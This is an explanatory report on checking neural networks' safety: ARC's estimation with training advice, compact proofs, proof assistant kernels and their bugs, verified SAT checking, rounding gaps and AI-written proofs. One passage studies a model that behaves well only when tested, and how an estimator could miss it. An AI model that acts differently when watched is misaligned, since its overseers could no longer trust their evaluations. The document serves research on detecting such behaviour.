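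Reasoning from structure can require far fewer samples than direct testing when an event is rare. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the advice establishes that the conditions are independent, the estimator can multiply the probabilities and get 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, whereas a direct test would need about 10^18 samples to see one catastrophe.

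The result is an estimate, not a proof, because it assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof without that assumption could guarantee only that the catastrophe has a probability of at most one in a million, the probability of the rarest condition.

The advice isn't a certificate either. An estimator that answered a single question could read the answer from its advice, so ARC requires it to be accurate on average over randomly chosen questions about the network. But ARC doesn't require the estimator to check the advice. In ARC's example, a training program tries many random networks and keeps one that is unusually bad by chance. A program that monitors the training can report this, but it has no short way to prove it, so the estimator has to accept the report unchecked.

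Checking the advice would also take much longer. ARC estimates that the estimator's time limit would have to grow by a factor equal to the number of weights. A network with a trillion weights would need a trillion times as much computing, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible. Someone who receives only the weights and the advice must therefore either trust whoever recorded the advice or repeat the training.

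ARC's proposed limits on finding advice are generous. The advice may be about as large as the network, so a network with a trillion weights could have advice containing about a trillion numbers. That is too long for anyone to read, but people aren't meant to read it. The program that produces the advice may use about as much computing as training does. ARC describes doubling the training bill as a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

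### Is the explanation findable at all?

In an earlier post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC called finding explanations "a natural candidate for the main technical risk" in its plan. ARC had no simple argument that the search was feasible, only a partial one.

A crude model of training is a blind search through all possible networks. If an explanation is never larger than the network it explains, a blind search through all possible explanations takes no longer. The same reasoning applies to small steps. If an improvement to the network takes 10 bits to describe, a random search finds it in about 1,000 tries. If the matching change to the explanation also takes 10 bits, finding it takes about 1,000 tries too, and the two searches can run side by side.

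Some explanations can be hard to find because they are larger than the thing they explain. ARC's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a simple rule. The rule is perhaps 200 bits long, but the explanation for some regularity in the grid might involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. A blind search might have to go through 2^250 patterns to find it.

ARC replies that such a pattern can affect the average behavior of a large random grid only if it appears there reasonably often. A program that uses as much computation on random grids as the model does should then find it. ARC conjectures that something similar always holds, so that finding an explanation never takes much more work than finding and running the network. The post gives neither a strong argument for the worst case nor a convincing counterexample.

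### What the finished weights can hide

ARC thinks a program given only the finished weights couldn't work in general, though it would be simpler to use because it wouldn't have to run alongside training. The argument relies on obfuscators from cryptography, which rewrite a program so that it behaves exactly as before but is very hard to read. Most cryptographers believe that a strong version, indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. With it, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and behavior.

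It could then be infeasible to learn anything about how the original program worked beyond what its behavior reveals. A neural network is also a program, so its weights could in principle obscure its structure in the same way. In that case, no efficient method that starts from finished weights could explain every network.

Finding a certificate is easy for anyone who saw how the code was rewritten. Suppose a short program is safe for a reason that takes one line to state, and an obfuscator turns it into a million lines of scrambled code. Whoever ran the obfuscator can hand over the original program and the random choices the obfuscator made. A checker reruns the obfuscator and confirms that it produces the same million lines. Given a general proof that the obfuscator never changes a program's behavior, this is a valid certificate, and checking it takes far less work than reconstructing it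 from the scrambled code.

Training leaves a less convenient record because it starts from random weights and changes them slightly at every step, rather than starting from a short, readable program. Rerunning it would confirm where the weights came from, but not how the network behaves. Somebody still has to work out what each change added, which ARC doesn't yet know how to do.

ARC also has a more practical reason for watching training. A network might learn something that people don't know, such as that a certain chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and use it in a harmful plan. If the advice records each fact as the network learns it, the estimator can use the same facts. ARC argues that extracting them all from the finished network would be infeasible.

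Like the hardness results for finding circuits, the obfuscation argument concerns the worst case. It rules out a method that works on every set of weights, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces obfuscated weights. It also points to a limit of ARC's plan, which can't help with a network whose training nobody recorded. A developer would have to train that network again from the start.

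### Estimates for random and trained networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Its estimator describes the values in each layer by their averages, their spread and how they vary together, then uses that description to compute the next layer's, without ever running the network on an input.

Suppose a single node multiplies two independent inputs by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results, and that both inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum follows the same distribution, since its variance is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After ReLU, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Calculating this takes a few operations, whereas estimating it to within about 1% by random testing would take about 21,000 inputs. The next layer is harder because the outputs of ReLU nodes no longer follow a normal distribution and depend on one another. The estimator therefore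 tracks further statistics, called cumulants, which describe these departures from normality and independence.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* gives results for MLPs, which are plain networks without attention, with n nodes in each layer. To reach error ε, sampling takes work that grows as n²/ε², while the estimator's work grows as n/ε². In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 nodes, the best versions of the estimator beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the FLOPs. With the compute needed for N samples, their estimates for rare events with probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N were sometimes within 30% of the true value.

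These figures count FLOPs. The estimator was often slower than sampling in elapsed time, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize it for the hardware. Its computation also grows faster with depth than sampling's does. ARC used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another one. This worked but did not outperform ordinary training.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) conjectures that estimating by reasoning from a network's structure can match any other method, provided that the estimator is given the weights' training history. The intuition is that choosing deliberately what to check should never be worse than checking at random. Random weights have no training history, so results for them don't test the part of the conjecture that matters for trained networks.

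In a trained network, a few complicated relationships between nodes can matter far more than they would by chance. The advice would have to identify these for the estimator. ARC's 2025 post described partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. The advice has room for tables of coefficients that describe the network's output, and ARC believed a program could build them up during training. ARC still needed a way to add up an infinite series based on these tables quickly enough. It could do this by brute force if the hidden layer was enormous, but not yet for more moderate sizes.

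As of June 2026, ARC had no non-trivial problem involving structured advice that it fully understood. Winer wrote that good small examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Winer's post was still the newest listed on ARC's blog in mid-November. ARC had also launched a public contest to improve its estimators, but it is about random networks.

Small trained networks have also proved difficult. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with 8 to 1,408 weights that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest model ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. The next larger model it studied seriously has 432 weights, and ARC failed to explain it fully.

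Gross and colleagues obtained useful bounds for the largest-number network, which is much bigger. Their task was easier in one respect, because a proof can put small effects into an error term and only has to establish a lower bound. A full explanation has no error term, so it must account for small effects, and an estimator that has to beat sampling must account for them too.

### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

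ARC's blog presents a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about obstacles to the plan. A central problem is what should count as an explanation for something a network learned from data. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training texts do. The reasons Paris became the capital lie in French history, not in the weights, so the explanation has to take it as given that the training texts say "Paris".

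But allowing plain facts in an explanation risks letting in too much. "The model behaves well whenever someone tests it" is also a regularity in the data. If the advice included this as a plain fact, the estimator would miss a model that behaves well only during tests, which is the case ARC worries about. So there has to be some way to separate facts that need no further explanation from behavior that does.

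Searching for explanations can also take too much work. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon circles the Earth, but has never connected the two. A program that looked for the deepest explanation might use all its compute rediscovering gravity and never get to the model's dangerous behavior. The program should explain only what the model has learned, but it's not obvious how to specify that as the goal of a search.

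ARC's later work partly answers the question of effort, because nobody has to decide in advance which random details to explain. The advice describes only structure, and the estimator uses its own computing budget to handle details that have none. In an example from ARC's 2025 post, a network's output depends only on the first 10 bits of a 100-bit input, and the outputs for those 1,024 combinations look random. The advice only has to mention the 10 bits. The estimator then runs the network on as many of the 1,024 combinations as its budget allows and assumes that the remaining outputs are split evenly between 0 and 1.

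ARC now proposes that the estimator may use samples to learn facts about the world, such as what the inputs look like, because the inputs have not been optimized to deceive anyone unless somebody has tampered with the data. The estimator must work out the network's behavior from the weights instead of from samples, because training has selected the weights for looking good to people. For example, it could use samples to estimate the average of the inputs and then calculate from the weights what the network does with inputs of that kind.

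This rule is clearer than a list of permitted facts, but its value depends on separating the two in practice. Real texts include writing by people and other models who also try to make a good impression. ARC says it has spent very little time on the problem of real data and has not yet worked through the technical questions. The reply makes the plan more specific, but ARC has still not carried it out on any trained network.

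### Changing the network to suit the proof

Gross was pessimistic about compact proofs for large models as developers deploy them today. He told Filan that he expected little beyond running the model on the data and merging a few nearly identical inputs, such as two capitalizations of the same word. He saw a better chance in high-stakes uses where developers would accept the drawbacks of changing the model to make its behavior provable. He knew of no fundamental obstacle there, though he expected the work to be very hard.

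Changing the weights can make a proof much shorter even if the network's behavior stays exactly the same. The function used earlier to illustrate branch and bound,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

is never more than 1, but the interval method could only prove a limit of 3 for x between −2 and 3. A different network computes the same function as

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

The last ReLU's output can't be negative, so the network's output can't be more than 1. This proof takes one line, needs no splits and covers every x. The ordinary training loss doesn't favor the second network, because it depends only on the outputs, which are identical for both networks.

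Certified training makes certificates easier to find by using intervals during training. At each step, the training program calculates an interval for each node as well as the ordinary outputs, and it adjusts the weights to make even the worst output allowed by the intervals correct. This requires two extra numbers for each node, a lower and an upper limit, so a step takes about three times as much computing as ordinary training in a simple implementation. After training, a verifier can settle many claims with the same quick interval calculation and needs fewer splits for the others.

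Certified training usually lowers accuracy. Some patterns help a network label unaltered images but lead to wide intervals, and certified training reduces the network's reliance on them. Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers with methods meant to make verification easier, but one of the classifiers still labeled only 83.5% of test images correctly and had a proof for only 66.0%. A certificate is less useful when the network is less accurate, so a developer has to weigh the guarantee against the lost accuracy.

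Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, is a gentler option for networks that already work well. In 2025, Gross was advising projects that tried to use it to shrink the small unstructured errors that make worst-case bounds loose. In the largest-number network, the best limit on the noise in the attention scores that avoided multiplying the four weight tables together was 97, while a number's score rises by only 7 when the number is one larger.

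A worst-case limit of this kind scales with the product of the four tables' sizes. If fine-tuning halved the noise in each table, the limit would fall by a factor of 2⁴ = 16, to about 6. That is less than the gain from a single step up in number, so the noise could no longer make the network prefer a smaller number to a larger one. Deleting the noise entirely may not hurt performance. Gross thought that replacing the network's attention table with its one main pattern improves performance slightly. In general, though, the same weights take part in other calculations, so cleaning up one part of a network can damage another.

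Gross distinguished noise that does nothing from noise that is a side effect of something useful. A network can't simply remove the second kind. It often stores many features as vectors, or directions, in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random vectors barely overlap. This keeps the features mostly separate, but proving it means comparing every pair. Gross suggested arranging the vectors systematically, so that a general argument can bound their overlap.

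One such arrangement uses vectors with 3,721 entries, split into 61 blocks of 61. Each quadratic formula with whole-number coefficients from 0 to 60 gives one vector. Each block has a single nonzero entry, whose position is the remainder when the formula's value at that block's number is divided by 61. Two different formulas can agree in at most two blocks, because 61 is prime and a quadratic equation then has at most two solutions. Any two vectors therefore overlap by at most 2/61, or about 3.3%.

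There are 61 × 61 × 61 = 226,981 such vectors. Comparing all pairs directly would take about 2 × 10^14 operations, while checking that each vector has the right form requires reading about 8 × 10^8 entries. The largest overlap between any two vectors is also smaller than the roughly 11% expected among that many random vectors. Ordinary training won't produce this arrangement, so a developer would have to impose it on the network and train the rest of the weights around it, which might reduce accuracy.

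Where people understand what part of a network does, they could replace that part with ordinary code. For the largest-number task, one line of code always returns the right answer, and its proof is trivial. Few useful tasks are so easy to write as code, which is why people train networks for them. Replacing only part of a network also leaves the rest to be analyzed. Proving that the code does exactly what the old weights did would require proving things about those weights, which was the original problem, so it's usually simpler to treat the combined system as new and prove things about that.

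All these methods certify the changed network, not the original. The developer has to deploy the changed version, retest abilities that the proof doesn't cover, and repeat the extra training for each new network. This work is part of f, the finding cost per network in the cost inequality, and doesn't shrink as the number of networks grows.

Choosing a suitable architecture before training can reduce the computation needed later. Gross pointed out that DeepSeek-V3, a language model with between 600 and 700 billion weights, uses only about 40 billion of them on each token, so running it takes about as much computation as running a model with 40 billion weights. This reduces the work of finding exactly how the model performs on a dataset by running it on every input, but it also makes that brute-force method harder to beat.

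## Checking a very large proof by machine

A checker has to confirm a certificate no matter how it was found. The FLOP counts so far assume that the checker does arithmetic as fast as ordinary software. The most trustworthy checkers are far slower, and the usual ways of speeding them up add to what the reader has to trust.

### Why the finder doesn't have to be trusted

A proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) has a large part that helps people write proofs by running search programs and filling in missing steps. A small part, the kernel, reads the finished proof and checks that every step follows from a short list of logical rules. In his doctoral thesis, *Performance Engineering of Proof-Based Software Systems at Scale*, Gross (2021) calls this design the de Bruijn criterion. A small program is easier to inspect, and because the kernel can check any theorem, its bugs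 are unlikely to make it accept the mistakes in one particular proof.

*Formalizing Flag Algebras in Lean* (2026) uses certificates to prove limits on how often patterns can occur in graphs. A custom program reads a certificate made of tables of numbers and proposes a proof, which Lean's kernel then checks. If the certificate has a wrong entry or the program misreads it, Lean reports an error and the proof is left unfinished, so no false theorem is accepted.

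Kernels can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous question about whole numbers, produced with AI help. Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of an obviously false statement. According to the Lean team's postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a fix followed within an hour. Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug that month with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

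Running a second, independently written kernel helps but isn't a complete safeguard. According to the release notes on the Collatz bug from Lean (2026), nanoda, an outside kernel, did not have the bug. But Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. In another case described by Lean, nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel.

### Why arithmetic is slow in a kernel

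A processor multiplies two numbers in a single instruction, but a kernel computes by rewriting expressions. In the simplest encoding, 3 is "the successor of the successor of the successor of zero", and multiplication is a rule for unfolding such expressions. The 32-bit numbers common in neural networks have 24 significant bits. Multiplying two 24-bit whole numbers in this encoding could take up to 2^48, or 280 trillion, steps.

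Developers have added faster arithmetic to proof assistants. Gross's thesis reports that Rocq gained 31-bit integers in 2007, and later 63-bit integers and 64-bit floating-point numbers. These additions speed up calculation but enlarge the part of the proof assistant that must be trusted.

Large calculations can still be slow. *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (2026) reports that the largest checks can take the kernel hours and hundreds of gigabytes of memory, while compiled code makes the same checks practical for everyday work. In *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026), an analysis of a trading card game, the kernel either got stuck on the matrix calculations or ran out of time.

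Suppose a kernel manages 10,000 arithmetic operations per second, though real rates depend heavily on how the calculation is written. The cubic proof for the largest-number network needs 34 million FLOPs, so it would take about an hour instead of a fraction of a second. Brute force on the same network would take about 450 years.

The cubic proof keeps its advantage over brute force when both run inside the kernel, because the kernel slows them equally. Brute force outside the kernel takes about a minute on ordinary hardware, and the cubic proof inside the kernel is still faster if the kernel slows it by less than a factor of about 4 million. Wu and colleagues' verifier for group-operation networks is only about three times faster than brute force, so inside a kernel it would almost certainly take longer than running every input with ordinary code, though the brute-force result would depend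 on trusting that code.

### Proving the checking program correct

The main remedy is to write a checking program inside the proof assistant and prove once that it returns "true" only when the claim holds. Checking a certificate then means running that program, with no need to write out a separate logical step for every multiplication. Compact proofs already have this structure, with the general argument Q proved once and the computation C run for each network. Where the program runs determines what must still be trusted.

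The safest choice is to run the checking program in the kernel, which adds nothing to the trusted part but may require rewriting the program. *Machine-Checked Certificates for the Geometric Half of the Minimum Kochen-Specker Bound* (2026), on a problem from quantum physics, gave its program a fixed budget of steps so that the kernel could evaluate it. If the program runs out of steps, it rejects the certificate, so the budget can't lead to a false theorem. The kernel took between 0.5 and 1.8 seconds per certificate. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) split a search of numbers up to 100 trillion into many chunks and ran it in the kernel.

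Lean can also compile the program to machine code and run it. *A Lean 4 Framework for the Radii Polynomial Method* (2026) explains that Lean then records the answer as an axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. The theorem therefore also depends on Lean's compiler and the software that runs the code. The card-game analysis has 145 proofs of this kind and notes that a single compiler bug could invalidate all of them.

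Compiling can speed up a long calculation but slow down a short one on a large input, because translating the input can take longer than the calculation. Gross's thesis reports that Rocq's native compiler lists prime numbers two to five times faster than Rocq's older bytecode evaluator. In one test with a large input and a short calculation, however, the native compiler needed 1.7 seconds, while Rocq's built-in evaluator, which translates nothing, needed 0.79. A network's weights are a large input, so compiling helps most when checking the certificate takes a lot of arithmetic with each weight.

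The checking program can also run entirely outside the proof assistant, as a separate tool that reads certificates from files.

| Where the checking program runs | What has to be right besides the logic and the statement | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| In the kernel | The kernel | Slowest |
| As compiled code started by the proof assistant | The kernel, the compiler and the software that runs the code | Much faster on long calculations |
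| As a separate verified tool | The system that verified the tool, the compiler, and any unverified code for input and output | Can match unverified tools |

### A proof of 200 terabytes

Logic solvers have produced some of the largest certificates. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same color, but that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot.

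A coloring that works for 7,824 takes about a second to check. Proving that no coloring works for 7,825 means ruling out 2^7825 possibilities. Heule and colleagues wrote the problem as a list of true-or-false conditions and split it into a million cases. Finding the proof took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or two days on 800 processor cores. They first estimated 300,000 hours, then reduced that by hand-tuning the rule that chooses the splits.

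The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 hours. It was too large to share even after compression, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that records only how to split the cases. Anyone can use the file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours and then check it, for a total of about 29,000 hours, which is not far below the original search. The smaller file saves storage, but the person checking the proof must redo much of the work of finding it.

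Their checker was unverified. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the solving step in 508 days of processor time and converted the proof to a more detailed format in another 871. Checking the detailed proof, which filled 389 terabytes, with a program proved correct in Rocq took 2,608 days. Verified checking took about five times as long as solving, but it confirmed all one million cases.

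The conversion adds hints, which spare the checker a search. Take four conditions:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

A solver outputs the step "a" with the hint "1, 2". The checker sets a to false. Condition 1 then forces b to be true, which contradicts condition 2, so the checker adds "a" as condition 5. The hint for the final contradiction is "5, 3, 4". Condition 5 makes a true, condition 3 then forces b to be true, and condition 4 fails. Without hints, the checker would have to search the whole list for the conditions that matter. A wrong hint can't prove anything false, because the step it belongs to fails the check.

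With better hints and software, verified checking can now be about as fast as unverified checking. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced LRAT, a hint format that covers all the techniques used by leading solvers of the time, and a verified checker almost as fast as the usual unverified checker. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, contain an empty hexagon. The solver's proof went straight into a verified checker as it was produced, which added little time and avoided storing large files.

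Philipp (2026, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*) tested a newer verified checker on 65 proofs of 10 megabytes to 4.6 gigabytes. On a laptop, the checker was as fast as the fastest unverified checker with one thread and took 38% of that checker's time with eight. AI agents wrote the new checker and the proofs that verify it. Philipp also reports that drat-trim, a widely used unverified checker, could accept false proofs. Drat-trim had added the hints for the verified check of the Pythagorean proof, but a mistake in the hints could only have made a step fail.

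Philipp's project also shows how easily a correctness proof can leave part of a program uncovered. When someone deliberately swapped two commands in an early version, the program still passed verification but printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The correctness proof covered the decision to accept or reject a proof, but not the command that reported the decision. Philipp's agents then extended the correctness proof to cover that step.

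### Why checking can take longer than anyone can wait

Checking time can also grow much faster than the size of what is being checked. Gross ran into this while generating verified code for the arithmetic on very large numbers that cryptography needs. The code had about three lines for every machine word used to store a number.

| Machine words per number | Time to generate and check the code |
|---|---|
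| 2 | about 14 seconds |
| 4 | just under a minute |
| 8 | about 20 hours |
| 17 | over 4,000 millennia (extrapolated) |

The largest case has only about 51 lines of code. The largest example Gross ran took about 211 hours. Generating the code took 14 seconds, and confirming in Rocq that it matched the output of the verified generator took the rest.

Comparing two expressions can be very fast or very slow, depending on the order of the steps. A checker can confirm that the factorial of 1,000 equals itself by noticing that both sides are written the same way, but it does unnecessary work if it multiplies everything out first. Gross solved his problem with a 21-character instruction that changed the order of Rocq's steps. The time still grew exponentially, but slowly enough for his purposes. Finding the instruction required detailed knowledge of Rocq's internals, which most users don't have.

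In his interview with Filan, Gross blamed this kind of slowness almost entirely on the proof assistants, not on the difficulty of the mathematics. Checking time often depends on details such as how many assumptions are in scope or how many parts of the proof the user has postponed. He estimated that at most two performance engineers had ever worked on Rocq in its roughly 40 years, so he expected many easy improvements.

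His thesis gives some support for this view. It describes changes that made parts of Rocq much faster, but leaves open how to design a proof-writing system that adds no needless delay. *10 Years of Superlinear Slowness in Coq* notes that Rocq can't check certain proofs in time proportional to their length, although this should be possible in theory. Rosario (2025) continued work on the problem in *Prototyping a Scalable Proof Engine*, a master's thesis at MIT.

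Gross's extrapolation isn't a forecast for neural networks, because his slow step compared complicated expressions, whereas a network certificate mostly repeats simple arithmetic. In his thesis, he recommends moving this kind of work into a checking program that is proved correct once. But someone still has to write that program carefully enough that its speed doesn't depend on hidden details of the proof assistant.

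### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most proofs about networks treat weights and values as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers round after almost every operation. Near 16,777,216, for example, 32-bit numbers can only represent even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. Now take a network that computes

ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

We can prove that the output equals x exactly for any positive x, but a computer using 32-bit numbers returns 0 when x is 1. The proof is correct, though it describes a different function from the one the computer runs.

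Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but people can look for inputs where rounding matters. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2020 that exploited rounding errors to defeat claims of robustness.

The network rounds when it runs, and the checker may also round when it checks the proof. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the proof checker built into the Marabou verifier uses floating-point numbers. Desmartin and colleagues' verified checker is written in Imandra, a language for both running programs and proving things about them. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

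A checker can avoid rounding by using exact fractions, but they get long. Multiplying two 24-bit numbers can give 48 bits, and a product of ten such numbers can need 240. The radii polynomial project shortens numbers by rounding some of them up to a grid with spacing 10^−60. An upper bound that is rounded up is still an upper bound, so the proof remains valid and the bound gets only slightly looser.

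Exact fractions remove rounding errors from the checker, but the deployed network still rounds. A proof about that network must either limit the difference between its rounded and exact outputs or represent the rounded arithmetic directly. Philipp's agents took the second approach for small formulas by translating 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic into true-or-false conditions for a logic solver. This is exact but takes a lot of computation, since the basic method of multiplying two 24-bit numbers uses 576 products of single bits.

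Gross and colleagues (2024) leave both gaps open in their compact proofs. They ran C in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library that rounds, while their argument on paper covers only exact numbers. The gaps probably matter little for the largest-number network, because the right answer usually leads by at least 7 points and a single rounding changes a 32-bit number near 50 by at most about 0.000002. Turning this estimate into a proof would require bounding the rounding errors across the whole calculation.

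### Defining networks inside a proof assistant

A correctly checked proof can still be about the wrong network. Developers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format and give that file to a verifier. George and colleagues point out that the exported network may handle details such as padding, the extra values added around the edge of an image, differently from the original. The certificate is then valid for the exported network but not for the one the developer intended.

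Their TorchLean library tries to close this gap by defining the network in Lean as a graph of operations, such as multiplying by a table of weights or applying ReLU. Lean can interpret the same graph with exact real numbers for a proof, 32-bit numbers for running the network, or intervals for bounding its outputs. Outside verifiers can also supply certificates, which Lean checks against this graph.

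TorchLean includes transformers and can train networks as well as run them. But large calculations run on graphics processors through outside code whose correctness is assumed without proof. A theorem about the graph covers the graphics processor's output only if that code behaves as described. Compiled evaluation similarly requires the reader to trust more code in return for speed.

### Proofs that a computation took place

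Cryptography can also shorten checking. A simpler method shows how a few random tests can replace a long calculation. Suppose someone claims that multiplying two 64-by-64 tables, A and B, gives the table C. Recomputing C takes 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 multiplications. A checker can instead pick a list r of 64 random whole numbers and compare A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes only 12,288 multiplications. If C is wrong and each number in r comes from a range of a million values, the two results agree with a probability of at most one in a million.

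Succinct proofs extend this idea to an entire computation. The finder runs the program, records every intermediate value and encodes the record so that a single false step would corrupt most of the encoding. The finder must then use cryptography to commit to the record before learning which random places the checker will test. The checker needs only a few tests, however long the computation was. The result depends on cryptographic assumptions and has a tiny chance of error, so it isn't the kind of proof a kernel requires.

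The finder does the work of encoding. In *Certified but Private*, the cryptography for a small digit-reading network took about 4,500 times as long as the calculation it confirmed, and it also kept the weights secret. The ratio may be very different for larger networks.

At that ratio, a succinct proof of the brute-force run on the four-number network would turn a minute of computing into about three days. For twenty numbers, the finder would first have to do the 2^148 FLOPs of brute force, which is impossible. The method confirms that someone carried out a computation, but it doesn't find a shorter argument. It can be applied to one, such as the cubic proof, where the same ratio gives about 150 billion operations, still roughly 900 times fewer than brute force. But ordinary code already checks the cubic proof in a fraction of a second, so the main benefit would be keeping the weights private.

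Succinct proofs also limit what we can infer from a short checking time about how well someone understands a network. A succinct proof of a brute-force run would take very little time to check, but the person who made it wouldn't need any insight into the network.

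## Proofs written by AI systems

A kernel applies the same rules to every proof, so its result doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Language models now write machine-checked proofs quickly and often cheaply. Human labor was the largest uncounted input to the compact proofs for small transformers, so these models could reduce the labor needed to find a certificate.

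### Propose, check, repair

Most AI provers run a loop between a language model and a proof assistant. *VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for Lean. The theorem is already written in Lean's language and stays fixed throughout.

1. The model writes five complete proofs.
2. Lean checks them. It either accepts a proof or reports the line that failed, an error message and the goal that remained at that point.
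3. If all five fail, the program keeps the steps before each failing line as new starting points, because Lean has already confirmed them.
4. Standard automatic routines try to replace the failing step, without any call to the model.
5. If that doesn't work, the program picks a promising starting point, and the model writes six new endings. It sees the earlier failures and Lean's messages.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until Lean accepts a proof or the budget of ten rounds runs out.

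One test problem is to show that a number above 10 that is both a perfect square and a perfect cube must be at least 64. If it were smaller, its square root would be below 8 and its cube root below 4, which leaves only a few combinations to try. All five first attempts followed this plan and failed at the same step, because Lean's arithmetic routine couldn't confirm that the cube root is below 4. Lean had accepted the steps up to the square root. The model continued from there with a more explicit argument, that a cube root of 4 or more would make the number at least 64, and Lean accepted the proof.

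An AI system that rarely writes a correct proof can still be useful if a sound checker rejects every incorrect one, because a low success rate then only increases the number of attempts needed. Without such a checker, most accepted proofs could be wrong. If only one attempt in 100 is correct, a reviewer who wrongly accepts 5% of the bad proofs would accept about five bad proofs for every good one.

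Detailed error messages also help. When Acharya and colleagues hid them from the model, it proved four or five fewer theorems. A rival method that gave the model no feedback proved at most four theorems beyond those solved in the first round, while the full loop added 37 with one model and 53 with another.

### The bill for easy theorems

Acharya and colleagues tested the loop on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition problems already written in Lean. Claude Haiku 5.5 proved 212 of them for $1.44 in total, and GPT-6 Luna proved 202 for $2.25. Both are inexpensive models, at 50 cents per million output tokens, and each run cost less than one cent per theorem attempted.

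Failed attempts account for much of the cost. The first round with Claude Haiku cost $0.67 and proved 175 theorems. Work on the other 69 cost another $0.77 and left 32 unproved. Theorems that the search proved took about one and a half rounds on average, while those it didn't prove took nearly four. By a rough count, at least about two-thirds of the rounds went to theorems that the system never proved.

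It is therefore worth giving up early on theorems that seem unlikely to be proved. After the first round, a model estimates each theorem's chance of success, and theorems below 10% get a budget of two rounds instead of ten. With Claude Haiku, only two of the 23 theorems in that group were provable within the budget. Limiting these theorems to two rounds lowered the cost of the search by 29% for Claude Haiku, with one theorem lost, and by 21% for GPT-6 Luna, with five lost.

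The dollar figures cover model calls but not the computers that run Lean. Lean has to load its mathematical library at the start of each run, so the program puts all the candidate proofs into one file to load it only once. Even so, a theorem that needed the search took three to five minutes on average.

These theorems are easy by research standards. People had already solved the problems, and half of the proofs accepted in the first round were at most two or three lines long. Proofs from the search were longer, typically 13 to 17 lines. On CombiBench, a harder set of 55 combinatorics problems, the same system with Claude Haiku proved only 17.

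### Proofs about programs

Proofs about programs are closer than olympiad proofs to the kind needed to certify a network's behavior. Gross told Filan that they require less ingenuity but are far longer and more tedious, since they may have to track hundreds of variables through thousands of cases.

*Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI prover called LemmaNet. A separate tool, Frama-C, reads a C program along with notes on what each part should do, and produces logical statements called verification conditions. If all of them are true, the program does what the notes require. LemmaNet tries to prove each condition in Rocq.

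The conditions can be much harder to read than the ideas behind them. For example, a program from the Linux kernel reads text two characters at a time, so its reading position never falls behind the start. Frama-C's version of this fact takes more than 20 lines, full of details about memory layout and integer ranges. LemmaNet's language model restates the fact in simple terms, then proposes lemmas that connect the restatement to Frama-C's version. Rocq checks the lemmas and the final proof of the original condition, so a bad restatement wastes effort but can't lead to a false result.

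LemmaNet proved 298 of 641 conditions from programs averaging 43 lines, and 66 of 300 from larger projects such as the Linux kernel. The proof phase cost an average of $0.36 per condition for the first set and $1.03 for the second, and proposing lemmas beforehand added $0.12 and $0.17. The median proof-phase costs were much lower, at $0.07 and $0.37, so a minority of hard conditions accounted for most of the cost. The tests used GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, and stopped after ten minutes or 100 steps, so a current model with more time would probably do better. But a program counts as verified only when all its conditions are proved, and LemmaNet proved only 22% of the conditions from the larger projects.

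The system in *Towards Automated Formal Verification of Backend Systems with LLMs* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) can also make use of failed proof attempts. When it can't prove that a piece of business software meets a requirement, it tries to prove the opposite, and if that works, it has found a bug. If both attempts fail, a person has to look. The system proved over half of the requirements, at an average cost of $2.19 per API, a function that one program offers to others.

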